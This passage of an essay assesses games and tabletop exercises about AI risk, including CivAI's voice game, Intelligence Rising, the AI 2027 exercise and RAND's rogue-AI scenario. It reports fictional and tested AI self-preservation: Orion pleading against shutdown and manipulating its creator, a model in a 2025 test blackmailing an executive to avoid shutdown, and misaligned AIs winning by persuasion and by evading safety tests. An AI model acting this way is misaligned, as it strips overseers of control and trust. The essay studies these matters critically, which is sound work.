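All three designers decided in advance that a careless approach to AI ends in catastrophe, so their games are no answer to someone who doubts it. Opposite rules would make the opposite lesson just as vivid. If the limit on CSER's risk counter were 8,000 instead of 800, players could probably ignore safety centres and win. A designer who thought the worry was nonsense could make a game in which every safety lab wastes money while patients die waiting for an AI to cure them.

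This is correct as a complaint about evidence. Losing to an AI in a game should not raise anyone's estimate of the real risk unless the game draws their attention to an argument they had not considered.

It doesn't follow that such games teach nothing, since a game can show how a conclusion follows from its premises, even when it can't show that the premises are true. Take a very simple game with four AI companies, using invented numbers. Each company chooses to be careful or to race. Every company that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance that AI destroys the world, in which case all four score zero. If the world survives, careful companies score 1 and racing companies score 1.5. A company's average score then depends on what the others do:

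| Other companies that race | Average score if careful | Average score if racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Each player does better by racing, whatever the others do. But when all four race, each averages 0.90, less than the 1.00 they would get if all were careful, and the world ends in 40% of games. Many people find it surprising that this can happen when no player is wicked or stupid, and playing a few rounds is a good way to grasp it.

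The result also depends on the numbers. If each racing company adds only 1 point of risk, four racing companies average 1.44 each, and from their point of view the race was a good idea. If the risk stays at 10 points but racing earns a company only 1.1, a company that races alone averages 0.99, so nobody has a reason to start. Players would learn only the argument's conclusion if the designer fixed and hid these two numbers, but they could learn what that conclusion depends on by changing the numbers and playing again.

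Some conclusions don't have to be built into a game's rules. *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas*, a forum post, proposes a version of the strategy game *StarCraft* in which players can build a supercomputer that brings in a more skilful human player to help them. Only the newcomer knows whether they are "aligned", and win only if their summoner wins, or "unaligned", and win only if everyone else loses. The summoner can surround the supercomputer with tanks and threaten to destroy it. The designer has not decided whether that is enough to control a more skilful player, so the participants would find out by playing. This design builds in less of its conclusion than the HypnoDrones do, although the designer would still choose the share of unaligned newcomers, and a strong *StarCraft* player is a poor stand-in for a superintelligence.

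### Do players notice the argument?

Bogost answers the charge of manipulation differently. He says that *Take Back Illinois* does not leave players "brainwashed", because once they understand the campaign's position they can investigate it, agree with it or reject it. *Universal Paperclips* is unusually open to this kind of inspection because anyone can read its source code in a web browser.

Some people do dispute the rules. The Rock Paper Shotgun reviewer objected to the visible risk counter, and Cook to the inevitable takeover. But both already knew the subject and were writing about the mod for an audience. Ordinary players may be less likely to question the rules. In the MetaFilter discussion, one commenter pointed out that *Civilization* presents history as the steady rise of eternal nations under undying rulers. Another, who had played the series a good deal, admitted having "turned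 a blind eye" to this until then. That is only one person, but experiments with a climate game, covered later, also suggest that players absorb the odds a designer has chosen.

Miguel Sicart makes almost the opposite criticism in *Against Procedurality*. He thinks arguments made through a game's rules, Bostrom-style or otherwise, matter less than Bogost and his followers suppose, because a game's meaning comes from the people who play it. Players bring their own values, change or ignore rules, and often play to spend time with other people. When a persuasive game leaves them no room for this, he writes, "The designer, in this case, plays the player." Sicart also observes that designers who claim to convey meaning through rules alone tend to explain it as well. Rod Humble, for example, made *The Marriage*, an abstract game about being married, and then explained its rules and their meaning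 on his website.

Bogost's own *Cow Clicker* (2010) supports Sicart here. It parodied Facebook games by having players click on a cow, wait six hours and click again. According to Schmalzer, it attracted more than 50,000 players within months, and many of them missed the joke and enjoyed the game. If the inventor of procedural rhetoric could not make his point through rules alone, a less experienced designer with a more complicated point should expect difficulty too.

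*Universal Paperclips* has had a similar reception. Some reviewers took it to be about capitalism and others about addictive games, and a writer for Vice's technology site enjoyed it but could not work out what Lantz was trying to say. Lantz wanted players to think about games as well as AI, so these readings are not mistakes, but they do mean that a person can finish the game without thinking much about AI risk.

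Sicart faults his opponents for having no data, but he offers little himself beyond references to research on online multiplayer games, and he concedes that players are somewhat more predictable in single-player puzzle games. *Universal Paperclips* gives its lone player few ways to depart from its script, so Sicart is probably wrong about how people will play it, though he may well be right about how they will interpret it. Bogost's defenders deny that he ever left players out. First Person Scholar's *In Defense of Procedurality* argues this using *Civilization* as its example. Settling the dispute requires asking players, because scholars cannot do it by interpreting games more closely.

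### How many people played, and what changed

Nobody appears to have published a survey of players' beliefs before and after playing any of these three games, or a comparison of players with people who read the same argument in a text.

About two million people have played *Universal Paperclips*, according to the essay *2017: Universal Paperclips*, and Wired reported that most of the 450,000 who played in the first 11 days finished it. A campaigner's article about Bostrom's thought experiment is unlikely to hold that many readers for hours. Even if the game taught each player no more than a leaflet would, it might do more good overall because so many people chose to play it.

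The evidence that Universal Paperclips changed anyone is anecdotal. A writer for Vice describes a friend who got choked up as his probes consumed the last of the universe, and who asked her to hold his hand. She doesn't say whether he thought any differently about AI afterward. The best-known testimony for the Cambridge mod comes from Avin, who Gizmodo reports said that playing it made him think more deeply about the dangers of AI, but he managed the project and studies existential risk professionally. One of his stated aims was to see how players respond when they have to make decisions about AI themselves, but no results seem to have appeared.

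There is even less evidence about *The Choice Before Us*. The first responses to Nick's announcement came from readers of LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed AI risk for many years. One liked a detail of the design. Another played for about a minute, expected to be confused about the goal, and found that the text appeared too slowly. These comments are useful to a designer, but they come from people who already knew the argument, and Nick made the game for people who don't know it.

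Researchers could test *Universal Paperclips* without much difficulty by randomly assigning people who have never heard of the thought experiment to either play the game or read Bostrom's version. A month later, they could ask both groups why an AI with no ill will toward humans might still harm them. They could also ask which parts of the story Bostrom or Lantz had assumed, because a player who could answer only the first question would have learned the argument but not how to judge it.

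## We Need to Talk, a game of spoken argument with AI characters

In *We Need to Talk*, an online game that CivAI released in August 2025, the player argues aloud with AI characters that answer in real time. The player completes each episode by persuading a character to change its mind. The characters reason, laugh, whisper, cry and yell. According to Speech Technology's *CivAI Launches AI Voice Game to Demonstrate the Future of AI*, CivAI built the game with voice technology from the major AI companies.

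The game has three storylines. One consists of painful personal conversations, for instance with a sick friend or an estranged father. Another consists of strange encounters with AI in the near future. The third, *The Orion Project*, is about existential risk, and follows a fictional company, BrainAI, that creates an AI called Orion that is more intelligent than humans.

### Asking an AI's permission to shut it down

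After a prologue, the story begins in a coffee shop on 13 April. The player's old friend Patrick, a researcher at BrainAI, knows that Orion has surpassed human intelligence. Company policy requires him to report this, but after talking to Orion he plans to keep it secret, and the player has to talk him out of it.

CivAI's *Shutdown*, the next episode, takes place a day later in BrainAI's laboratory. The player is now the researcher who created Orion and has spent weeks in conversation with it. Before the call starts, the player reads that the researcher has decided to report the breakthrough but wants to shut Orion down personally first. The researcher doesn't need Orion's permission but feels guilty and wants it anyway, so the player's goal is to get Orion to agree. Orion has grown attached to the researcher and "desperately wants to continue existing". The player has to explain to a distressed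 voice why it should accept being shut down, and the voice can answer every reason the player gives.

CivAI's *On Hold* is set a week later. The player becomes the head of the Orion project and learns that Orion had been manipulating the researcher all along. BrainAI's security team has also noticed unexplained activity on the network. The player must persuade the chief executive, Eric Ward, to pause development. Ward has put $2 billion and three years into Orion, and he doesn't want to upset his board or fall behind his competitors.

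A player who felt sorry for Orion in the laboratory now has reason to wonder whether Orion engineered that pity. This is effective procedural rhetoric because the player has experienced the manipulation firsthand. CivAI lists the lack of an easy off switch among the dangers of advanced AI. *Shutdown* makes the unusual argument that a switch can be hard to use even when nothing suggests it is broken, because the person in charge of it has become fond of the machine.

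### What the game demonstrates and what it stages

Someone who loses an argument to Orion learns that a present-day AI system can follow an unrehearsed spoken argument, reply to the point and sound upset. BrainAI, the plot, and Orion's superhuman intelligence and wishes are fiction. CivAI's *Why did we make this?*, an article that accompanies the game, acknowledges that the makers had the AI act so that "it seems like it has goals". Those goals depend on the storyline. In CivAI's *Let Me Help*, an AI of the same name pleads for more freedom so that she can relieve human suffering.

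A live demonstration differs from a story as evidence because it could not happen if the system lacked the ability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI can argue fluently aloud. Reading a story in which an AI does so should leave them at 20%, since an author could write it whether or not AI had the ability. Ten minutes of arguing with a real system should bring them close to 100%. But if they also think there is a 20% chance that a superhuman AI would resist being shut down, Orion's pleading should not change that figure, because CivAI could just as easily have made an Orion who was happy to be switched off.

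Researchers can invent a situation without dictating how an AI behaves in it. Anthropic did this in a 2025 test, and Hou and colleagues included an account of it in their packet of warnings about AI. In a simulated company, a model threatened to expose an executive's fictional affair unless he cancelled plans to shut it down. Nobody had told the model to blackmail anyone, so the test, unlike Orion's pleading, is some evidence of how real models behave when they face a shutdown.

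### The makers' case, and the missing evaluation

Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, told Speech Technology that the game is meant to overcome "the indifference many people have around AI". ChatGPT can be very stupid, he said, so people easily miss how capable AI is becoming. CivAI adds that OpenAI and Google chose the obliging personas of ChatGPT and Gemini, and that the same technology can behave in many other ways. People who know AI only as a polite assistant will therefore underestimate how well it can argue, persuade and pursue goals.

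The game proves the point about personas by presenting a dozen others. But the same point should make players wary of Orion's tears, since a developer can choose a desperate persona as well as a cheerful one. CivAI offers less support for the claim about indifference. It cites no survey, and in the polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, most people already say they are concerned about losing control of AI, although few treat it as a priority. Part of the message is also out of date, since CivAI described AI agents in 2025 as "right around the corner" and they are now in common use.

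CivAI warns players that the characters' crying, shouting and other signs of distress may unsettle them, and that some scenarios may be triggering. The warning is sensible, and it shows that CivAI expects the voices to upset even people who know they are talking to software.

No published study seems to have tested how the game affects its players, and there is no before-and-after survey like the one Kestin and Soares ran at their Harvard talk. CivAI (2025) launched the game after six months of development and invited people to play and "let us know how you do". A year later, that announcement was still the latest issue of its newsletter.

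The existing testimonials are about CivAI's other demonstrations. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* quotes Josh Lowenthal, a California legislator who let CivAI imitate his voice and face, calling the presentation "a wake-up call for policymakers". An election security official in Arizona said that more people now tell him they really get it. These reactions were to deepfakes, a threat that already exists, so they are a poor guide to what players learn from a fictional superintelligence.

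### Do human-like machines distort judgement?

Critics of phrases such as "the model thinks" worry that they lead people to credit software with abilities it lacks. If wording can have this effect, a sobbing voice might have a much stronger one. Hou and colleagues' 2026 experiment mainly tested the wording. They gave 718 Americans with no background in computer science three articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. About half read versions that used human-like language, such as a statement that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". The rest read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers,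 how far testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society.

The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues tested its effect using Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. On 12 of the 13 measures, the results were roughly four to nine times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had an effect of the size they considered meaningful. The result for the other measure, about whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. By contrast, the packet of warnings clearly shifted two of the 13 measures.

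Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because they changed some of the phrasing in the ordinary articles, whereas the packet of warnings described blackmail, catastrophe and Geoffrey Hinton's fears about his own life's work. The experiment also didn't test the effect of hearing a machine cry. They note that human-like language could still have an effect over months of exposure.

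An older laboratory study comes much closer to Orion's situation. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all of them students, spent about ten minutes with a robot and could then choose to switch it off. The robot objected for some participants, and they were more likely to leave it on. The objection had this effect even though it was no evidence that the robot wanted to stay on, since an experimenter in another room was secretly controlling the interaction.

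Similarly, a player's reluctance to shut Orion down is not evidence that a future AI would want to survive. But the study does support the other message of *Shutdown*, that people may hesitate to switch off a machine that begs them not to.

### When fear moves people and when it makes them turn away

*The Orion Project* resembles what health researchers call a fear appeal, a message that describes a danger in order to make people act. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. They worked better when they described the danger as severe and likely to affect the audience personally, and when they assured people that the recommended action would help or that they could take it. Fear appeals also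 worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, instead of a repeated one.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. In 89 of their samples, participants saw messages that mentioned death, so the finding counts somewhat against Trippenbach and colleagues' view that people turn away from reminders of their own mortality.

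*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined the reassurance more closely. Across 158 comparisons, fear appeals had a stronger influence when they told people the recommended action works, but telling people they were capable of taking it made no detectable difference. This is not fully independent confirmation, because Albarracín worked on both reviews and the later one includes more than half of the earlier one's sample.

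A popular theory explains why reassurance might matter. Frightened people who believe they can do something try to control the danger, while those who feel helpless try to control their fear by avoiding the subject or playing it down, according to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*. *Appeal to fear in health care* reports that Janis and Feshbach had identified such defences in 1953. People stopped paying attention, turned on the person who was frightening them, or forgot and minimised the threat.

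Researchers still disagree about how often this happens. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which opponents of fear appeals maintain that they work only in very rare cases. Evidence about behavior can also be limited. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and fear made no difference in that study.

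*The Orion Project* gives players a frightening story but little to do about it. Players can plead with a chief executive in the game, but few will ever meet one. A vaccination campaign can truthfully tell people that the vaccine works, but nobody knows whether writing to a politician would reduce the risk from AI. CivAI's founders also avoid pitching specific policies to lawmakers. This makes their work look less like propaganda, but if the health research applies to AI, it also makes fear less likely to lead to action.

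These reviews also count a fear appeal as successful if people move towards the recommendation, whether or not they end up with an accurate idea of the danger. This matters a great deal for AI, though hardly at all for tetanus, because doctors know how dangerous tetanus is.

It is also unclear whether a frightening message works better when people can interact with it. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* (Engelbrecht, van der Laan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with an online story about the consequences of heavy drinking. Some students controlled how the story turned out, while others had no control and received stories matched to those of the first group. Among the 123 students in the analysis, control made no detectable difference to their intention to drink less or their confidence that they could. Earlier studies conflicted. One game seemed to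 distract children from its message, while another strengthened people's intention to quit a harmful behaviour more than a brochure did. Researchers could test *We Need to Talk* the same way, by having one person argue with Orion and another listen to the recording.

### Is it fair to persuade people through their feelings?

CivAI acknowledges that players may be convinced partly by "the emotional voice" in which the AI makes its points. Such a voice could serve the opposite cause equally well. In *Let Me Help*, the AI character Orion describes human suffering that she could relieve if people trusted her with more freedom, and the player's task is to refuse. A company that wanted looser rules could keep the speech and change the player's goal. If a technique persuades people equally well of true and false conclusions, being persuaded by it is no reason to trust the conclusion. CivAI itself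 warns that AI can drive people into psychosis with its words, so its use of an emotional AI voice to raise the alarm is somewhat uncomfortable.

The best defence of frightening players is that people can read calmly about a danger and still misjudge it. Someone may read that AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, agree, and feel nothing, though the same odds would frighten them before an operation. On this view, a game that frightens them makes them take seriously something they already believe, rather than bypassing their judgement. A game can also let players find out how hard it is for them to refuse an AI that speaks to them, which a written account can't do.

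This defence doesn't apply to everyone. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million and is unmoved by it is not numb. Frightening them without giving them a new argument would make their feelings fit their beliefs less well.

Whether the persuasion is fair therefore depends on what the player believed beforehand and which feeling remains afterwards. One test is whether the player would still feel the same after learning how CivAI made the scene. Players would still be astonished at how well a machine can argue, because the machine really did it. But a player who came to believe that AI systems secretly long to live should drop that belief on learning that CivAI gave Orion that wish. CivAI explains this in its article, but players can finish an episode without reading it. It would be better to tell them as soon as the call ends, while they are still upset.

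## Intelligence Rising and the AI 2027 exercise: role-play for experts and officials

A player of *We Need to Talk* argues with software, inside a story that CivAI wrote. In a tabletop exercise, other people play the chief executive, the president and sometimes the AI, and any of them may refuse, cheat or do something nobody planned for. Organisers of AI exercises often invite experts and officials, usually both to help them understand the risk better and to learn from them how an AI crisis might unfold. An exercise could achieve one aim and fail at the other.

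### How Intelligence Rising works

*Intelligence Rising* began in July 2017 as a role-play with no fixed rules. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute explored the idea with Shahar Avin of CSER, who also managed the *Civilization* mod. A larger group turned it into a structured game at a 2019 workshop, according to *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025). The game is meant to explore plausible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI.

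The players race to build that AI. In the version that came out of the workshop, they form four teams. Two represent states, such as the United States and China, and two represent technology companies, such as Google and Baidu.

Each turn, every team can take two policy actions, which can be almost anything its members think of, from proposing a treaty to hacking a rival. The limit forces teams to prioritize, since a government that uses both actions on a foreign threat has none left that turn for safety rules at home. Each team also decides how to divide its research effort among the branches of a technology tree, a chart made by the designers that shows which discoveries depend on which others and what applications they lead to.

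Each team commits to its actions before it knows what the others have chosen. The facilitator then works out the results of all the actions together. The results depend partly on each team's budget and on its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power, which are roughly its influence, its military strength and its ability to hack and resist hacking.

Because the teams commit in secret, a public promise is risky to keep. Suppose two companies announce that they will both slow down. Each must decide how to spend its research effort before it can see whether the other has kept its word. A company that slows down while its rival cheats may never catch up.

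A session lasts about four and a half hours on average and ends with a debrief, in which the players drop their roles and discuss what happened.

Players of *Intelligence Rising* can try almost anything, unlike players of the *Civilization* mod, who can make only the moves that its developer programmed. Because no computer can calculate the results of such open-ended play, the facilitator has to judge whether an unusual plan would work. Players who disagree with the ruling can't check it against source code.

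### Forty-three games, as the facilitators remember them

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. A specialist in drawing out expert knowledge led a structured discussion with the game's three senior facilitators. The discussion covered what decision-makers need to hear about AI, which storylines kept recurring, and how running the game had changed the facilitators' views.

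Players repeatedly made international agreements that then came under strain. Cybersecurity was often critical to AI development, and unexpected crises sometimes changed its course dramatically. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude from this that races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial to reducing catastrophic risks, that companies' interests are hard to reconcile with those of nations, and that AI capabilities could change quickly and radically.

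These lessons may well be right, but the games are poor evidence for some of them. How fast AI can advance in the game depends heavily on the designers' technology tree, so no number of games could show that real AI will advance quickly. The designers also made the teams race to build something dangerous, so it would have been much more surprising if racing had done no harm in the 43 games.

Patterns that depend on the players' choices are more informative. Policy actions are open-ended, so nobody has to propose a treaty. If group after group proposes one anyway, that is some evidence that people seek treaties when an AI race frightens them.

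Whether the treaties survive is harder to interpret, because players sometimes break them and the facilitator may have to rule on whether a cheat gets away with it. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the facilitators believe such a treaty has a 30% chance of holding and rule accordingly. About 13 of the 43 games would then end with a treaty intact, whatever would happen in the real world. Running another hundred games would measure the facilitators' belief more precisely but wouldn't show whether it was correct.

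The study also relies on the facilitators' memories of almost 200 hours of play over four years, and people remember a spectacular game more easily than a dull one. Three of the paper's four authors developed the early versions of the game, so they have reasons to remember it as a success. The paper highlights places "where we believe the game has been effective" in exposing participants to the complexities of governing AI, but this is its authors' own judgment. Participants might agree, but the paper doesn't include a survey of their views.

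Evidence from the games' participants may exist, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that evaluations "have been conducted" with them and that forthcoming work would discuss those evaluations. Nearly two years later, that work, by Mani and colleagues, does not seem to have appeared. Although *Intelligence Rising* is one of the longest-running exercises about AI catastrophe, no one has published a measurement of what its players learned, or a comparison with people who spent the same amount of time reading or listening to a talk.

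### An afternoon as a misaligned AI

*AI 2027* is a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025. In it, AI becomes better than the best human researchers at building AI, which leads to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one terrible for humanity, and the outcome depends on choices by the American and Chinese governments and other influential groups. The forecasters also run a tabletop exercise that starts from the same premise but can end in other ways.

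In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, describes playing the AI 2027 exercise with about a dozen people around a conference table. The people playing the US president and the president's chief of staff sat opposite him, and a man playing the entire AI safety community sat on his left. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months, during which AI systems became more capable at the pace the forecasters had predicted.

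Adler played the AI, and his first task was to roll dice to find out what it valued. The roll went badly for humanity. His AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity if the two conflicted.

The dice are an improvement on *Universal Paperclips*, in which the AI's goal is always the same and always disastrous. In the exercise, the AI might turn out to share human values, which the organisers think is also possible in reality. The dice also reflect Adler's and the organisers' belief that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want.

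Somebody has to decide what each number on the die means, and that decision affects how often games end in catastrophe. Suppose that four of the six faces produce a misaligned AI, that misaligned AIs win three-quarters of their games, and that aligned AIs never take over. Humans would then lose half of all games (4/6 × 3/4). If only one face produced a misaligned AI, they would lose one game in eight, even if everybody played just as well. The share of games that end in catastrophe is therefore not an estimate of the real risk. At most, players can learn something about how often a misaligned AI would win.

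Even that is uncertain, because a human plays the superintelligence. Adler says his plans were probably all worse than those a real superintelligence would devise, which makes the exercise too easy for the human side. It may be too hard for them in other ways, if the forecasters have overestimated how quickly an AI could gain the abilities they grant it. Nobody can say which error is larger, because there is no real superintelligence to compare Adler with.

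Adler says in his title that the afternoon changed how he thinks about AI risk. He described the set-up and his role on the forum LessWrong, and published the takeaways separately in his newsletter. He says he and many other researchers already thought that nobody knows how to control what AI systems value, so that belief can't have come from the game. He writes that the role gave him a perspective on "what it's like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI".

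If the exercise really changed Adler's views, that is notable, because written warnings barely changed those of the AI experts in Severin Field's experiment. But Adler is one person who chose to share his reaction, and players whose opinions stayed the same would be unlikely to write an article about it. The organisers could find out how common his reaction is by briefly surveying every player before the game and again a month later.

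### The same exercise with a different starting point

The organisers also run variants, and the winner can depend on which government is worried about AI and competent. A participant has described two such sessions. One began with an American government that was far more worried and competent than the participant expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, but it was also determined not to let the United States dominate AI. Everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

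The participant attributes the difference to bargaining power. A country signs a treaty if it prefers the treaty to the outcome without one. Without a treaty, the United States would probably win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover, so China gains from almost any deal that guarantees it a share of the benefits. China has nothing comparable to offer an American government that is ahead and isn't afraid of a takeover. In the session, China couldn't even persuade trading partners such as Brazil to back its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. It also had little time, since the game started only about nine months before superintelligence.

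The two results add little support to this argument, though it is worth taking seriously. Even if each version were equally likely to go either way, two sessions would have different winners half the time. The AI's goals were also redrawn for each game, and in the session that China lost, the AI was strongly power-seeking, though it had some ethical constraints. One of the organisers thought that China could have pushed for a deal earlier and more aggressively, and wanted to replay the scenario to see whether it could win. With a different person playing China, the session might therefore have suggested the opposite conclusion.

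The human victory is even less informative because the session started with a superpower that had already decided to do what most people worried about AI takeover want. It may have tested whether such a government could get others to agree to a pause, but not whether any real government would try.

The AIs won the other session largely through persuasion. Once AI advice became indispensable, everyone with any power had an AI adviser, and the AIs used conflicts between humans to achieve their goals. The participant wasn't sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the exercises. If the session had assumed less persuasive AIs, the winner might also have been different.

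### RAND's rogue-AI crisis

RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs shorter exercises, mainly to find out what a government would need in a crisis. It calls the series Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence). *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on security. The facilitator played the national security advisor, who chairs the meeting.

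The exercise takes two hours and has two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack has struck driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to advise the president. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through the world's computers and have started to take over factories. They don't communicate, so their motives are unknown.

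The players' advice depended above all on who had carried out the attack. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread. A government can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week, so a wrong guess about the attacker could ruin the chance of responding correctly.

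The players therefore wanted the government to be able to analyse an AI system quickly and trace where an attack came from. They noted that AI companies employ most of the people who could do this. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres, better defending critical infrastructure, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

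Most of their other recommendations were about preparing before a crisis. They wanted a plan, agreed with manufacturers, for shutting down particular machines without shutting down everything. Some thought the off switches would have to be physical, because an AI might have taken over any software switch. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. They also wanted a way to attack the AI itself, with ideas ranging from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, and a private channel to Beijing, set up in advance, for discussing rogue AI.

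Not every group thought of the same things, though, as Smith and colleagues recorded:

| What participants raised | Exercises, out of four |
|---|---|
| Who carried out the attack | 4 |
| Whether more attacks would follow | 4 |
| Whether the government could shut down the affected machines | 4 |
| The need to cooperate with China against a rogue AI | 4 |
| How the public would react | 2 |
| The AI has probably compromised ordinary communications | 1 |

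The two groups that discussed what to tell the public could not agree. Some participants wanted to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, as a kind of civil defence. Others feared that vigilantes would smash equipment the country needed to recover.

Some of the main findings follow directly from how RAND wrote the scenario. The players wanted to identify the attacker because the organisers had hidden its identity and then asked how to respond. Many players also thought that an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but Smith and colleagues attribute this to how far the AI had already spread. The players might have been much more hopeful if RAND had given them the same news two days earlier.

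The exercise is also barely interactive. RAND wrote both turns in advance, so the news in the second appears to be the same whatever the players recommended in the first, and nobody plays the AI or China. Smith and colleagues call it a tabletop exercise, but by Gruetzemacher and colleagues' distinctions it is closer to a decision game, in which people respond to a prompt and their choices don't affect what follows. That makes it easy to repeat, and RAND designed it to need no preparation so that many different groups could play. The drawback is that players don't experience the consequences of a bad choice.

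Although the players took the roles of officials, only 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Analysts made up 11 of the 12 players in the third run, and only the fourth run consisted entirely of officials. Many of the recommendations are therefore what analysts think a cabinet secretary would want, and an actual secretary might want something else.

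### What a played scenario is evidence for

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that games are among the most feasible ways of anticipating the future of AI. Citing Bartels (2020), they list more modest uses for policy games: drawing out experts' ideas of how a problem works, comparing decisions made under different conditions, finding new options, and judging players' actions against a standard. A game could do any of these well without showing what will happen.

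Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped design crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, gave a good reason to play anyway. He pointed out that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them, however brilliant or careful they are. Other people can think of some of those things, especially opponents looking for a way to win.

The table from RAND's exercises partly supports his claim. Players in all four runs wanted to coordinate with companies, allies and China, but only one group is on record as noticing that a rogue AI would probably be inside the telephone and computer networks they planned to use. The point is obvious in hindsight, but the other three groups contained experienced people, and their plans depended on those networks just as much.

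This also shows why a cheap exercise that many groups can play may be more useful than a single elaborate one. If each group has a 25% chance of noticing a particular problem, the chance that at least one of four groups will notice it is 68% (1 − 0.75⁴). With ten groups, it is 94%.

The *AI 2027* exercise produced an even less predictable idea. In the session that the AIs won, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power, and Taiwan suddenly became more important because it makes most of the advanced chips. If, for example, the world had 100 units of computing power and Taiwan's factories added 3 a month, a month's production would be 3% of the total. If missiles destroyed 70 units, it would be 10% of what remained. The participant who reported this realised that Taiwan's importance could also rise suddenly without a war. A new and much more efficient kind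 of AI could need a new kind of chip, and the world's existing chips would then quickly lose much of their value.

*Intelligence Rising* does less well by Schelling's standard, at least in the published account. An attentive reader could have listed the paper's general lessons about races, treaties and cybersecurity without playing, though individual games may have produced many surprises. CSER promises participants futures that non-experts probably wouldn't have thought of, so the odd events in particular games may be more interesting than the recurring patterns.

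Schelling's argument also supports any discussion with other people, including an ordinary meeting. To show that playing adds something, organisers would have to give similar groups the same scenario and the same two hours, ask some to play and the rest to list problems, and have outsiders count the good ideas. None of these exercises included such a comparison. A game with live opponents, which the *AI 2027* exercise has but RAND's lacks, would have the best chance of producing more good ideas than the lists.

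Eliezer Yudkowsky worries about how people use a scenario afterwards, and in a 2007 essay he warned against generalising from fictional evidence. When he tried to discuss advanced AI, people often brought up *The Matrix* or the *Terminator* films as if they were records of real events. A storyteller has to pick one version of events, usually an exciting one, and doesn't say how likely it is. People who have seen the story then find that version easy to imagine and start their thinking from it, even if they know it is fiction.

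An exercise might be more misleading than a film in this respect, because the players remember taking part. It also has several authors, and nobody controls all of them, which makes it less like a film. How far Yudkowsky's warning applies depends on who decided what:

| Exercise | What the organisers decide | What the players decide |
|---|---|---|
| *Intelligence Rising* | Which discoveries are possible, and whether risky plans succeed | Where to spend research effort, and whether to compete or cooperate |
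| *AI 2027* exercise | How quickly AI improves, and what goals it might have | How governments, companies and the AI respond |
| Robot Insurgency | Who attacks, how far the AI spreads, and what happens in the second turn | What to recommend to the president |

Anything the organisers decided is fiction in Yudkowsky's sense, so it isn't evidence of what will happen. An official who leaves RAND's exercise thinking a rogue AI attack is more likely than they had thought got that belief from the scenario's writers, who didn't claim it. Smith and colleagues call AGI hypothetical and say it is unclear how a loss of control might happen.

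The players' decisions are real behaviour, but the players know that nobody will die if they are wrong. Their decisions are most believable when they go against the players' own inclinations. A request for a private line to Beijing is stronger evidence if it comes from officials who arrived distrustful of China than if it comes from AI safety researchers. The exercises would have to record players' opinions beforehand to allow this kind of comparison.

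A game can be a good source of ideas and a poor source of evidence for them, so Schelling and Yudkowsky don't really contradict each other. One way to use the ideas without treating the game as evidence is to check whether each idea holds without the story. The point about Taiwan does, since it is simple arithmetic about how many chips exist and how many the factories make. The point about communications does too, because any AI that had spread through the world's networks could disrupt them. People can therefore act on both points without believing in the missiles or the rogue agents.

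In the same *AI 2027* session, the AI companies failed to detect a power-seeking AI because their safety tests mostly covered flagrant misbehaviour that this AI would have avoided anyway. That isn't evidence that real tests have the same gap, but it is a good reason to examine them. The conclusion that "humans win if America leads a pause" doesn't hold outside the game, because it depends on the worried and competent president whom the organisers supplied.

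### The film, and the hope that governments will play

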